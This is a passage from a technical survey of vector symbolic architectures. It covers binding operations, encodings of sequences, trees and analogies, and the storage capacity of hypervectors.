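| Matrix binding (MBAT) | Real numbers, mean 0, variance 1/N | Add, rescale to length 1 | **c** = M**a**, with M an orthogonal matrix for the role | Multiply by the transpose of M | Yes |
| Sparse block codes | Blocks with a single 1 each | Logical OR, optionally removing some 1s | Add positions within each block, wrapping around | Subtract positions | Yes |

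Exactness in the last column applies only to a single pair. When a bundle holds several pairs, unbinding one role also turns the other pairs into noise, so every family in the table needs cleanup.

### A taxonomy of eleven implementations

Schlegel and colleagues sorted eleven vector symbolic architectures by three properties of their binding operations: whether the result resembles its inputs, whether binding is its own inverse, and whether unbinding is exact.

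Of the eleven, only *context-dependent thinning*, a scheme for sparse binary vectors by Rachkovskij and Kussul, produces a result that resembles its inputs. It combines the vectors with a logical OR and then removes some of the 1s, depending on the whole combination. It has no unbinding operation, so a system reads a bound vector by comparing it with every item in the codebook. The system also has to keep track of how many levels of binding the vector contains.

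Four implementations, Binary Spatter Codes and three versions of MAP, unbind by repeating the binding operation. Unbinding is exact for bits and for vectors of +1s and −1s. It is approximate in the MAP version that uses real numbers between −1 and 1, because squaring 0.5, for example, gives 0.25 rather than 1. In the version that allows whole numbers, it is exact for fresh random vectors but approximate for sums.

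The remaining six need a separate unbinding operation, which is approximate for HRR and VTB and exact for FHRR, MBAT and two sparse schemes. One sparse scheme shifts each block by its own amount, and the other shifts the whole vector by a single amount computed from the role.

The divisions between binding operations are less sharp than a taxonomy suggests. If FHRR's phases are restricted to 0° and 180°, its binding becomes self-inverse and equivalent to MAP's binding of vectors of +1s and −1s. Schlegel and colleagues remark that being self-inverse is a property of the vectors, though people usually attribute it to the operation.

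They also measured how quickly the approximate inverses degrade. They bound a random vector of 1,024 entries to as many as 40 other random vectors in succession, then unbound these one at a time without cleanup between steps. VTB kept the result closest to the original, followed by HRR, with MAP using real numbers slightly worse than HRR. An exact scheme would have returned the original every time. When the intermediate results are items in the codebook, a practical system can clean them up between steps, so the test overstates the error from approximate unbinding in those cases.

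### What the algebra helps and hurts

A binding is *commutative* if **a** ∘ **b** = **b** ∘ **a**. Every family in the table except matrix binding is commutative, and these families are also associative. This suits tasks in which several attributes describe one object and their order doesn't matter. A large red triangle can be represented as **large** ∘ **red** ∘ **triangle**, and a system can remove the factors in any order. *CogSys* builds its object vectors this way for visual reasoning.

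Commutative binding is a problem for language because words bound directly to one another give the same product in any order. *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015) objects that this brings back the problem binding was supposed to solve. Binding each word to a separate role vector fixes this for a flat sentence but not for a nested one. In the tree [[*small dogs*] [*chase cats*]], *dogs* is the right-hand item of the left branch and *chase* is the left-hand item of the right branch. Both roles come out as **left** ∘ **right**, so the tree has the same vector as [[*small chase*] [*dogs cats*]]. The usual fix is to reorder the entries of each operand by a different fixed permutation before binding, which *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) mentions in describing a version of Lisp built on HRRs.

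Self-inverse binding is at its best in a puzzle of Kanerva's: what is the dollar of Mexico? Suppose that one vector bundles the name, capital and currency of the United States, each bound to its role, and another does so for Mexico. Multiply the two records entry by entry. The product includes

(**currency** ∘ **dollar**) ∘ (**currency** ∘ **peso**) = **dollar** ∘ **peso**

because the two copies of **currency** cancel. Multiplying by **dollar** then leaves **peso** plus noise. The full product has nine terms, of which eight contribute noise, so with MAP vectors the cosine with **peso** is about 1/3. Schlegel and colleagues show that HRR cannot take this shortcut, since convolving **currency** with itself cancels nothing. It takes two steps, finding the dollar's role in the American record and then looking up that role in the Mexican one, and both records have to be kept.

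But self-inverse binding can also cancel roles that should be kept. In *dogs know that cats think that mice sleep*, the clause about mice is the object of a clause that is itself an object. The two **object** roles cancel, so the term for *mice*, **object** ∘ **object** ∘ **subject** ∘ **mice**, reduces to **subject** ∘ **mice**. Unbinding **subject** from the sentence vector then returns *dogs* and *mice* with equal strength.

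Although a bound vector resembles neither of its inputs, binding in most families also preserves the similarity between two vectors bound to the same third vector. Du, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing*, write this as sim(**a** ∘ **c**, **b** ∘ **c**) ≈ sim(**a**, **b**). For Binary Spatter Codes the two sides are equal, because XOR with **c** flips the same positions in both vectors.

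Schmuck and colleagues use binding to recognise hand gestures from four muscle sensors. They divide each signal into 21 levels and give neighbouring levels similar vectors, flipping a few more bits at each step until the top level's vector is unrelated to the bottom level's. They then bind each level's vector to a vector for its sensor. Because binding preserves the distances between level vectors, two slightly different readings of the same gesture produce similar records.

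Similar fillers are harder to tell apart, which matters when a system must return the exact word and not a near-synonym. If the noise in the retrieved vector is equally strong in all directions, the margin between two fillers with a cosine of s, measured against the noise, is √(1 − s) times the margin between unrelated fillers. Noise in any one direction falls as 1/√N, so two items with a cosine of 0.9 need about ten times as many dimensions as two unrelated items to be distinguished equally reliably.

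### One formula for all of them

All these bindings multiply entries of **a** by entries of **b** and add up some of the products. Hiratani and Sompolinsky write the general case as

c_k = Σ_i Σ_j P_ijk a_i b_j

where P is a table of fixed weights. Circular convolution sets P_ijk to 1 when i + j equals k, after wrapping around, and to 0 otherwise. MAP sets it to 1 only when i = j = k. The full tensor product gives every pair (i, j) an output of its own. For fixed k, the weights P_ijk form one row of a matrix W that acts on the outer product, so **c** = W(**a** ⊗ **b**). Because W is linear, it makes no difference whether it compresses each pair separately or the sum of all of them.

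This is why McCoy and colleagues can state that all major VSAs are special cases of linearly transformed tensor products. The remaining families need suitable vectors as well as a suitable W. XOR fits if each bit is written as a sign (+1 or −1), and FHRR fits if each phase is written as a pair of real numbers. For MBAT, each role has a vector with a single 1, and W applies the matrix that the position of the 1 selects.

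The result covers binding and plain addition, but not majority votes or the rescaling of a bundle, which are nonlinear. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021) similarly warn in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware* that addition with a threshold is not precisely linear.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that fitting linearly transformed tensor products to a trained network's vectors will succeed if the network uses any member of the family, so success does not reveal which member it uses. They accept this because their hypothesis concerns what the members share, which is that they all multiply roles with fillers and add the results.

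The family is very wide. If every filler and role has a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the outer product also has a single 1. W can then assign any vector to each pair, and the vectors for *dogs* as subject and *dogs* as object need not be related. A good fit is therefore informative only if the method cannot memorise the pairs.

### Is there a best binding?

With all the options in one formula, Hiratani and Sompolinsky could search for the best one. They gave unbinding the same general form, with its own table of weights, and looked for the weights that minimise the average squared error in the retrieved filler, relative to the filler's squared length. They assumed vectors with independent Gaussian entries.

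Ten numerical optimisations, each starting from random weights, all converged to an error of 1/5 for binding a single pair of 48-entry vectors into 48 numbers. HRR's error is 1/2 on the same measure. The measure allows unbinding to shrink its output to limit the error from noise. A change of coordinates revealed 8 × 8 blocks in the optimised weights, which had looked random. Each block multiplies *octonions*, numbers with eight components that extend the complex numbers as the complex numbers extend the reals.

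Suppose we want to multiply K-entry vectors so that multiplying by **b** can always be undone, up to a scale factor, by the same kind of multiplication. A classical theorem shows that this is possible only for K = 1, 2, 4 and 8, so eight is the largest possible block size. We have to cut longer vectors into blocks of one of these sizes, and unbinding then returns each block of **a** multiplied by the sum of the squares of the matching K entries of **b**. That sum differs between blocks, which distorts the filler, but it varies proportionally less when it has more terms. The error is 2/(K + 2), which is 2/3 for ordinary multiplication of entries, 1/2 for complex numbers, 1/3 for four-component numbers and 1/5 for octonions, which have eight components. HRR has the same error as complex numbers, as expected, because it multiplies complex Fourier coefficients.

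This ranking depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. The error arises because the squares of Gaussian entries vary. The square of +1 or −1 is always 1, so MAP, which ranks last with Gaussian entries, has no error for a single pair of sign vectors. FHRR avoids the error in the same way, by fixing every magnitude at 1.

More pairs shrink the octonions' advantage. Let L be the number of pairs and N_c the number of entries in the bound vector. If unbinding has to return the filler at full strength, Hiratani and Sompolinsky prove that the error under any such rule is at least

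L × N / N_c

plus a term that does not grow with L. The proof requires only a mild condition, that the bound vectors make use of all N_c dimensions. When N_c = N, the error is L + 2/N for HRR and L − 3/4 for octonions, so with ten pairs the two stand at about 10 and 9.25. An error of 10 still leaves a cosine of about 0.3 with the right filler, enough for cleanup if the vectors are long.

The bound also shows that a larger vector can reduce the error. Hiratani and Sompolinsky describe a compromise between HRR and the full tensor product that folds the table of products into d × N numbers. Its error is close to L/d, so doubling the storage halves the squared noise.

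Their most surprising comparison is with a binding that has no design whatsoever, in which every weight in P is a random number. Its error is

(L × N / N_c) × (1 + N_c / N²)

which is almost exactly the lower bound as long as N_c is much smaller than N². With a codebook of 5,000 items and vectors of 96 entries, random binding picked the wrong item about as often as HRR did. Octonions did better for small numbers of pairs, a range that Hiratani and Sompolinsky consider relevant to the brain because people hold fewer than about ten items in working memory. In tests with 20 pairs and proportionally longer vectors, all three performed alike.

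An engineer would therefore choose convolution more for its low storage requirements than for its accuracy. Binding two 1,000-entry vectors with random weights requires storing a billion weights, while convolution requires storing none. A network that learns its own weights doesn't have this reason to prefer convolution, and a less orderly mixture of products could work almost as well.

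## Encoding sequences, trees and analogies

A binding operation attaches one filler to one role but does not specify what the roles should be. A list needs roles for positions, and a tree needs roles whose fillers can be other structures. An analogy compares two structures that share roles.

### Order in a sequence

A *permutation*, written ρ, rearranges the entries of a vector in a fixed way. The usual choice moves every entry one place along and the last entry to the front. For a random vector the result is nearly orthogonal to the original, and applying ρ again gives another nearly orthogonal vector. Writing ρⁱ for i applications of ρ, the sequence x₁, x₂, … becomes

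**s** = Σᵢ ρⁱ(**x**ᵢ)

*Cats chase dogs* is then ρ(**cats**) + ρ²(**chase**) + ρ³(**dogs**). It shares only the middle term with *dogs chase cats*, so the two sentences have a cosine of about 1/3 instead of 1. To read the second word, undo the permutation twice:

ρ⁻²(**s**) = **chase** + ρ⁻¹(**cats**) + ρ(**dogs**)

The last two terms resemble nothing in the codebook, and the whole vector has a cosine of about 0.58 with **chase**, so cleanup returns the right word.

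Permuting a sum permutes each of its terms, so a single permutation shifts every item in a sequence. Kleyko and colleagues use this to join sequences. If **s** has k items, **s** + ρᵏ(**t**) is **s** followed by **t**. The dot product of two sequence vectors roughly counts the positions where they match, so it is a poor measure of similarity when one sequence has an extra item at the front, which shifts every later item.

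The alternative is to give each position its own random vector **p**ᵢ and store Σᵢ **p**ᵢ ∘ **x**ᵢ. This sum has as many terms as the permuted one and is equally noisy, but unbinding a word from it also gives the word's position. Unbinding **chase** returns **p**₂ plus noise, and cleanup identifies the position. Unbinding cannot return a permutation because, as Kanerva points out, a permutation is not itself a hypervector. Finding *chase* in the permuted sum requires comparing the sum with ρ(**chase**), ρ²(**chase**) and so on until one matches. However, permutation needs no stored position vectors.

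HRRs can encode position i by binding a single position vector to itself i times. This does not work with self-inverse binding, because **p** ∘ **p** cancels. Neighbouring positions can also have similar vectors, so that a word that has moved one place still counts as a partial match. Kleyko and colleagues describe partial permutations, which move only some of a vector's entries, as a way to get the same effect without position vectors.

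Multiplying the permuted items instead of adding them produces a vector that is unrelated to the original if any item changes, which suits short fragments that should count as either identical or different. Schlegel and colleagues used this method to recognise 21 languages. For each language, they multiplied the permuted letter vectors of every three-letter fragment in 1,000 training sentences and bundled the products into one vector. They then assigned each test sentence to the language with the most similar vector. With 26 letters and a space there are 19,683 possible fragments, but the system stores only 27 letter vectors.

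For a stream with no fixed end, Kanerva suggests permuting the running total, adding the new item, and rescaling the result to a fixed length. The newest item has as much weight as all earlier items combined. Each step shrinks older items by a factor of √2, so an item from ten steps back has a cosine of about 0.02 with the total. That is only twice the typical cosine between unrelated vectors with 10,000 entries.

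### Structures inside structures

Since a bound structure is the same size as a word, it can fill a role itself. Take *Spot bit Jane, so Jane fled from Spot*, a simplified version of an example that Kleyko and colleagues take from Plate:

**BITE** = **bite** + **bite-agent** ∘ **spot** + **bite-object** ∘ **jane**

**FLEE** = **flee** + **flee-agent** ∘ **jane** + **flee-object** ∘ **spot**

**CAUSE** = **cause** + **antecedent** ∘ **BITE** + **consequent** ∘ **FLEE**

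We can find out who bit by unbinding **antecedent** from **CAUSE**, then **bite-agent** from the result. If every sum is rescaled to length 1 and unbinding is exact, the first step gives a vector whose cosine with **BITE** is 1/√3, or 0.58. The second step multiplies this by another 1/√3, so the cosine with **spot** is 0.33. Two more levels would reduce it to 0.11. Each extra level requires about three times as many dimensions to keep retrieval equally reliable.

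Cleanup between the steps stops this decline. Replacing the noisy version of **BITE** with the stored original restores the cosine for **spot** to 0.58, however deep the clause was. This requires **BITE** to be in the codebook, so a system that encodes a new sentence must store each clause's vector as it builds it, as well as the vector for the whole sentence.

*Chunking* applies the same idea to long lists. If one vector holds 27 items, unbinding gives a vector whose cosine with the correct item is only about 0.19. We can instead group the items in threes, group those nine chunks in threes, and bundle the three larger chunks into one top vector. Each bundle then holds only three vectors, and each retrieval starts from a cosine of 0.58. Reading one item takes three unbindings and three cleanups instead of one of each, and the codebook gains 12 chunk vectors. A wrong choice at an upper level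 also leads to the wrong part of the list. Schlegel and colleagues note that Plate proposed a separate "readout" machine to do this step-by-step decoding for HRRs.

Trees can avoid intermediate cleanup if each word is bound directly to its path from the top, as in Smolensky's scheme but without the growth in size. Kleyko and colleagues use one vector for *left* and one for *right*, and permute them once more at each level down. The tree [*cats* [*chase* *dogs*]] becomes

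**cats** ∘ **left** + **chase** ∘ **right** ∘ ρ(**left**) + **dogs** ∘ **right** ∘ ρ(**right**)

The permutations distinguish left-then-right from right-then-left and stop right-then-right from cancelling out. Multiplying the tree vector by a complete path retrieves the word at that path in one step, and the noise depends on the number of words in the tree, not on their depth. Looking up the position of a word such as *chase* instead gives a product of several unknown factors, which ordinary cleanup can identify only if the codebook lists every possible path.

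### What is the dollar of Mexico?

Kanerva's puzzle asks for a word that plays the same part in one structure as *dollar* plays in another. He worked it out with two-field records in his 2009 tutorial and returned to it in *What We Mean When We Say "What's the Dollar of Mexico?"* (2010). With three fields, the two country records are

**US** = **name** ∘ **usa** + **capital** ∘ **washington** + **currency** ∘ **dollar**

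**MX** = **name** ∘ **mexico** + **capital** ∘ **mexico-city** + **currency** ∘ **peso**

Let the vectors consist of +1s and −1s, so that repeated factors cancel. Binding the records gives a single mapping vector, **F** = **US** ∘ **MX**, and the answer to the puzzle is **dollar** ∘ **F**. Multiplying out gives nine terms, one for each pairing of an American field with a Mexican one:

| After multiplying by **dollar** | **name** ∘ **mexico** | **capital** ∘ **mexico-city** | **currency** ∘ **peso** |
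|---|---|---|---|
| **name** ∘ **usa** | dollar ∘ usa ∘ mexico | dollar ∘ name ∘ usa ∘ capital ∘ mexico-city | dollar ∘ name ∘ usa ∘ currency ∘ peso |
| **capital** ∘ **washington** | dollar ∘ capital ∘ washington ∘ name ∘ mexico | dollar ∘ washington ∘ mexico-city | dollar ∘ capital ∘ washington ∘ currency ∘ peso |
| **currency** ∘ **dollar** | currency ∘ name ∘ mexico | currency ∘ capital ∘ mexico-city | **peso** |

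Along the diagonal, the two fields have the same role, so the role cancels. Along the bottom row, the query cancels the American filler. Both cancellations happen only in the bottom right-hand cell, which leaves **peso** on its own. The other eight terms are products of at least three random vectors and do not resemble any word.

The nine terms have equal length and are nearly orthogonal, so their sum has a cosine of about 1/3 with **peso**. If a majority vote first reduces each record to bits, the cosine falls to 1/4, so the result agrees with **peso** in 62.5 percent of its bits.

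**F** answers other questions too. Multiplying it by **washington** gives **mexico-city**, and no query needs the original records. The shortcut fails for HRRs, where **currency** does not cancel. Schlegel and colleagues write the two-step alternative, with ⊘ for unbinding, as

**MX** ⊘ (**US** ⊘ **dollar**)

This takes more work per query but can be more accurate. If the role vectors are in the codebook, the system can clean up the noisy **currency** from the inner step before using it. For three-field records with exact unbinding, the final cosine with **peso** is then 0.58. The shortcut would need about three times as many dimensions to match this reliability.

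Without self-inverse binding, one can still make a single mapping vector by binding the Mexican record to the inverse of the American one. In Fourier HRRs, this adds the phases of each Mexican field and subtracts those of each American field, so the phases of **currency** cancel. *Distributed Representations Enable Robust Multi-Timescale Symbolic Computation in Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) solves the puzzle with an explicit inverse for fillers in sparse block codes, and **peso** is again the best match. A mapping made with an inverse has a direction, so finding the United States' counterpart to the peso requires inverting it. Kanerva's **F** works in both directions but does not encode which country came first.

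Both kinds of mapping fail when the records share a filler. Ecuador uses the US dollar, so binding its record to the American one produces **dollar** ∘ **dollar**, which is all 1s. A query for the Washington of Ecuador then returns **quito** and **washington** with equal strength, because multiplying by all 1s leaves the query unchanged. The two-step method with cleanup avoids this because it looks up the role *capital* and never binds the records to each other.

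Kanerva found the same problem with rules. He binds the vector for "x is the grandmother of z" to the sum of the vectors for "x is the mother of y" and "y is the father of z". Multiplying this rule by the sum of the vectors for "Anna is the mother of Bill" and "Bill is the father of Cid" gives a vector that most resembles "Anna is the grandmother of Cid", so one example is enough to draw the inference. But if the rule is that a brother's brother is a brother, the conclusion contains the same relation as the premises. Part of the rule then cancels to the identity, and the result most resembles one of the premises.

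Random vectors for *dollar* and *peso* carry no information about money, so the analogy between them depends entirely on their shared role. *Analogical Reasoning Within a Conceptual Hyperspace* (2024) addresses this by encoding concepts as points in a space of measurable properties. Its experiments are a proof of concept in toy domains.

### Ambiguous encodings and their remedies

In *Jane admires herself*, Jane is both agent and object. Unbinding either role returns **jane**, but unbinding **jane** returns **agent** + **object**, and a cleanup that reports only the best match will miss one of them. The system can instead accept every role whose similarity is above a threshold, but this risks a false match when the vector holds many items.

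The problem is worse when different individuals of the same kind fill the roles, as in *a little dog chases a big dog*. If both dogs are represented by the vector for *dog*, there are no separate vectors to attach the sizes to. Plate therefore represents each individual as a bundle of a unique vector and the vector for its kind, such as **spot** = **spot-id** + **dog**. Spot's vector still resembles **dog**, with a cosine of about 0.71. But every individual needs its own entry in the codebook, and any two dogs have a cosine of about 0.5, so telling them apart takes about twice as many dimensions as for unrelated items.

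The confusion over John and Bill also arises when two events use the same role names. If biting and fleeing both used plain **agent** and **object**, the sum of the two clauses would also be the vector for Jane biting Spot and Spot fleeing. Separate roles such as **bite-agent** and **flee-agent** prevent this but multiply the number of role vectors, and if those vectors are random, the system can no longer be queried for agents in general. Building both roles from a shared **agent** vector plus a specific one makes that query possible again but adds crosstalk, because unbinding **bite-agent** then also retrieves the one who fled, at about half strength. Binding each whole clause to its own role, as in **CAUSE**, keeps the general roles but requires an extra level of unbinding.

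With commutative binding, **doctor** ∘ **teacher** could mean the doctor of the teacher or the teacher of the doctor. Kanerva adds that XOR turns every pair of identical vectors into all 0s, so "the doctor of the doctor" has the same vector as "the teacher of the teacher". Permuting one member of the pair solves both problems:

**c** = **doctor** ∘ ρ(**teacher**)

The drawback is that the two members now need different unbinding procedures. Multiplying **c** by ρ(**teacher**) returns **doctor**, but recovering **teacher** requires multiplying **c** by **doctor** and then undoing the permutation. The new operation is also no longer associative, so programs that use it must keep track of how the items were grouped.

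In *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II*, Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) use the example of a turnstile that a token unlocks and a push locks. The vector **token** ∘ **locked** ∘ ρ(**unlocked**), where ρ is a permutation, represents the transition from locked to unlocked when a token is inserted. The sum of four such vectors represents the whole machine. Multiplying the sum by the current state and the input, then undoing the permutation, gives the next state plus noise. Without ρ, the vector for a push that leaves a locked turnstile locked would reduce to **push**, because the two copies of **locked** would cancel.

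### Uses in models of the mind

Cognitive scientists adopted these encodings because a network of simulated neurons can use them to hold a new structure without changing its connections. The best-known example is Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues presented in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012). Spaun simulates about 2.5 million spiking neurons, reads digits from images and writes its answers with a simulated arm.

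Spaun uses HRRs to store a list as a sum of digits bound to position vectors. It can therefore report the digit in a given position or the position of a given digit. Like people, it recalls the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. For puzzles modelled on intelligence tests, it unbinds consecutive items to estimate the transformation from one to the next, averages the estimates over several examples, and applies the average to the last item to predict the missing one.

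## How many items one vector can hold

The *capacity* of a vector is the number of items it can hold for a given dimension, codebook size and error rate. A short calculation predicts it well for random hypervectors. Capacity grows in proportion to the dimension and depends only weakly on codebook size, but it falls sharply if the items are similar.

### Signal and crosstalk

The vector **v** = **x**₁ + … + **x**_M is the sum of M random vectors, each with N entries of +1 or −1. To test whether an item **c** is in the sum, we compute its normalised match, **c** · **v** / N.

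If **c** is one of the stored items, its product with itself contributes N/N = 1. Each of the other M − 1 items contributes the dot product of two unrelated vectors, which has variance N before the division by N and 1/N after it. These contributions are independent, so their variances add up. An absent item gets no contribution of 1 and has M sources of noise instead of M − 1:

| | Mean match | Variance of match |
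|---|---|---|
| Stored item | 1 | (M − 1)/N |
| Absent item | 0 | M/N |

The signal stays at 1 regardless of the number of items, M, in the vector, but the typical size of the noise grows as √M. With 50 items, the noise is about 0.22 when the vector has N = 1,000 dimensions and 0.16 when N = 2,000.

The same figures apply to lists and records in which each item has its own random role, if unbinding is exact. Unbinding a role leaves the right filler plus M − 1 products that behave like new random vectors. The right filler has a mean match of 1, and every other item in the codebook, including the fillers of the other roles, has a mean match of 0.

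Cleanup returns the wrong item if any of these competitors has a higher match than the right one. For a single competitor, the difference between the two matches has mean 1 and variance (2M − 1)/N. It is a sum of many small, nearly independent terms, so for large N it is approximately Gaussian. The chance that this competitor wins is therefore

Φ(−√(N/(2M − 1)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x.

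### Choosing a dimension

With a codebook of D items there are D − 1 competitors. The *union bound* states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. The error is therefore at most D − 1 times the expression above. For positive x, Φ(−x) is less than e^(−x²/2), so

error < D × e^(−N/(4M))

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated error δ and solving for N gives the rule

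N ≈ 4M ln(D/δ)

Doubling the number of items doubles the dimension required, but the dimension grows only logarithmically with the codebook size and the inverse of the error rate. For 50 items, a codebook of 1,000 and an error of 1 percent, the rule gives 200 × ln(100,000), or about 2,300 dimensions. A codebook of a million raises this to about 3,700. The 1 percent applies to each retrieval separately. Keeping the chance of *any* error among the 50 items below 1 percent requires replacing D with M × D, which gives about 3,100 dimensions for the smaller codebook.

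The rule is conservative. At N = 1,000, a given wrong item outscores the right one with probability 0.00074, so about 0.74 of the 999 wrong items are expected to do so. Doubling the dimension to N = 2,000 cuts the expected number to about 0.0035, a factor of about 200, because the exponent in the error formula doubles.

If an average of 0.74 wrong items per retrieval match better than the right one, fewer than 74 percent of retrievals fail. All the wrong items are compared with the same right item, so when crosstalk gives it a low match, several of them exceed it at once. The exact calculation has to average over the random variation in the right item's match, as a theory of recurrent neural networks does.

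### The accuracy integral

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, describe storage as a network that updates its state once for each item:

**x**(m) = f(λW**x**(m − 1) + **item**(m))

The matrix W is the binding operation, and can be a permutation, a convolution with a fixed vector or a random rotation. The number λ controls decay and the function f can limit the size of the entries. With λ = 1 and no limit, the state after M steps is the sum of the items, each transformed by W a different number of times. Reading an item means undoing its transformations and comparing the result with the codebook.

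The probability of retrieving the right item is then

p = ∫ φ(h) [Φ(h + √(N/M))]^(D−1) dh

where φ is the density of a standard Gaussian. The variable h is the luck of the right item, measured in units of the noise. The bracket gives the chance that one competitor falls below it, and the power D − 1 requires all of them to do so. The integral has no simple solution, but a computer can evaluate it to any precision.

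For M = 50 and D = 1,000, it gives these results:

| Dimension | Wrong items expected to outscore the right one | Chance of a wrong retrieval | Information per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 12 percent | 0.41 bits |
| 2,000 | 0.0035 | 0.2 percent | 0.25 bits |

When a retrieval fails at N = 1,000, about six competitors therefore score higher than the correct item on average. The dimension needed for a 1 percent error is roughly 1,600 when calculated with the integral, compared with 2,300 from the rule.

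The integral depends on the dimension N and the number of items M only through the ratio N/M, and once M is large, it doesn't depend on the distribution of the vector entries. Frady and colleagues simulated sign vectors with permutations, HRRs, Fourier HRRs and random rotation matrices, and all four followed the predicted curve. The theory requires the entries to be independent and identically distributed, both within a vector and between vectors. W must also preserve lengths and take about N steps to return a vector to its starting point, because with a shorter cycle two positions in a long list would share a role.

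Damage to the vector changes only the ratio. If each sign in the retrieved vector flips with probability q, the signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q. Flipping a tenth of the signs therefore lowers the ratio as much as removing about 36 percent of the dimensions.

### Information per component

The last column of the table measures how much a reader learns about the stored list, divided by the number of components. With retrieval accuracy p, each item yields

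p log₂(pD) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)D/(D − 1))

bits, which is log₂ D when retrieval is perfect and 0 when it is no better than guessing. The vector with 1,000 entries makes many more mistakes than the one with 2,000, but it carries more information per entry. For a 27-letter alphabet, Frady and colleagues found a maximum of nearly 0.4 bits per component, while an approximation valid only for near-perfect retrieval gives 0.27. With large codebooks the maximum exceeds 0.5 bits. To operate near the maximum, a system needs some other way to correct the frequent errors.

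Storing items as a sum of vectors takes much more memory than storing them in a plain list. A list of 50 items from a codebook of 1,000 takes about 500 bits. A sum of 50 sign vectors with 2,000 entries takes nearly 8,000, because each entry is a whole number that takes about four bits. But a system can compare, bind or permute all the items in the sum in a single step, which a plain list doesn't allow.

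Keeping only the sign of each entry in the sum reduces storage to one bit per entry but weakens the signal. Each sign is a majority vote among the M stored items, and it agrees with a given item's entry with probability about 1/2 + 1/√(2πM). The ratio of squared signal to squared noise falls from N/M to 2N/(πM), so the vector needs about 1.57 (π/2) times as many entries to compensate. In the example this comes to about 3,100 bits, still far fewer than the unrounded sum requires.

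### Measured capacities

Schlegel and colleagues measured the capacity of the implementations in their taxonomy. For each one, they drew a codebook of 1,000 random vectors, bundled between 2 and 50 of them, and retrieved the same number of best matches from the codebook. They varied the dimension from 4 to 1,156 and repeated every combination ten times to find the smallest dimension at which 99 percent of the retrieved vectors were correct.

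In a further experiment they bundled bound pairs instead of single items. They then retrieved every role by unbinding its filler and every filler by unbinding its role. For 15 vectors or 15 pairs, the required dimensions were:

| Implementation | 15 vectors | 15 bound pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier HRR | 330 | 340 | +3% |
| MAP, whole-number sums | 470 | 490 | +4% |
| HRR | 510 | 520 | +2% |
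| VTB | 510 | 550 | +8% |
| MBAT | 510 | 570 | +12% |
| MAP, real numbers cut off at ±1 | 640 | 620 | −3% |
| Binary Spatter Codes | 750 | 750 | 0% |
| MAP, rounded to signs | 790 | 780 | −1% |
| Sparse vectors, shifted block by block | 320 | 410 | +28% |
| Sparse vectors, shifted as a whole | 320 | 570 | +78% |

The theory explains much of this table. For sign vectors with whole-number sums, the accuracy integral predicts about 480 dimensions, close to the measured 470, while the simple rule gives about 690. Multiplying 480 by 1.57 to account for majority voting gives about 750, which matches the figure for Binary Spatter Codes and is close to the 790 for MAP with rounding.

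In most families, storing bound pairs takes few more dimensions than storing single items, because unbinding turns the other pairs into random vectors, which add only as much noise as the other items in a bundle would. Even HRR, whose approximate unbinding adds noise about as long as the filler, needs only 2 percent more dimensions for pairs. With 15 pairs in the vector, this noise is comparable to that from one more pair.

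The Fourier HRR leads partly because each of its components is counted as one number, although it is a complex number with two coordinates. Frady and colleagues count each component as two numbers. By that count, the Fourier HRR needs 660 numbers for 15 vectors, more than the 480 that the integral predicts, because it keeps only the phase of each sum and so discards information, as majority voting does.

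Sparse vectors do not follow the Gaussian model. They are bundled by logical OR, which never removes a 1, so a stored item always matches completely. Errors occur only when the stored items happen to cover every 1 of an absent item. If 15 items have 18 ones each among 320 positions, they fill about 58 percent of them, and an absent item is fully covered with probability 0.58¹⁸, or about 1 in 18,000. This advantage shrinks when the bundle contains bound pairs. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the growing density of 1s may be the cause, since they did not thin the vectors after bundling.

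They also kept the bundle at ten items while enlarging the codebook. For every implementation, the number of codebook items that a vector could handle grew exponentially with its dimension, as the rule predicts, and the ranking of the implementations stayed the same. In *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020) tested plain sums and structured encodings of positions in space. They report that the upper limits on the number of concepts depend only on the vector's dimension.

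### Guarantees for every set

The derivation so far applies to a typical set of items, chosen without regard to the random vectors that represent them. Someone who has seen the codebook could instead pick 50 items whose vectors are all slightly similar to the vector of one absent item. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, show how many dimensions are needed to rule this out.

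Their analysis uses the *incoherence* μ of a codebook, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its vectors. Suppose all the vectors have the same length and a system accepts an item whenever its normalised match is at least 1/2. With M items in the sum, crosstalk can shift a match by at most Mμ, so the system identifies every set of M items correctly if μ is below 1/(2M). Random vectors have an incoherence of about √(ln D / N), so meeting this condition requires a dimension N proportional to M² ln D. If the guarantee only has to hold with high probability for one set fixed in advance, a dimension proportional to M ln D is enough.

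With 50 items, a codebook of 1,000 and a failure probability of 1 percent, the inequalities give about 370,000 dimensions for the first guarantee and 4,900 for the second. Even 4,900 is about twice the 2,300 from the earlier rule, mainly because crosstalk of 1/2 is enough to push an item across a fixed threshold, whereas the best-match rule fails only when crosstalk closes the gap of 1 between two items.

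The inequalities hold at every dimension without assuming Gaussian noise, so they support the linear scaling from the simpler derivation. The quadratic scaling matters when items are not chosen independently of their vectors, for example when an attacker selects the inputs.

### Bounds for particular operations

Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2026), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove how the dimension must grow for several operations besides checking membership. They treat a bundle as a random compression of a much longer list, which has one entry for every possible item and a 1 for each item present. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such random projections approximately preserve lengths and dot products, and the dimension they need doesn't depend on the size of the original list.

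In the table, n is the number of items or pairs in the bundle, D is the codebook size, δ is the chance of failure and ε is the tolerated error. The formulas omit constant factors, so they show how the required dimension grows but not its exact value.

| Family | Operation | Dimension sufficient, up to a constant | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, whole-number sums | Exact overlap of two sets, for P pairs of sets | n₁n₂ log(P/δ) | Independent random sign vectors; n₁ and n₂ are the set sizes |
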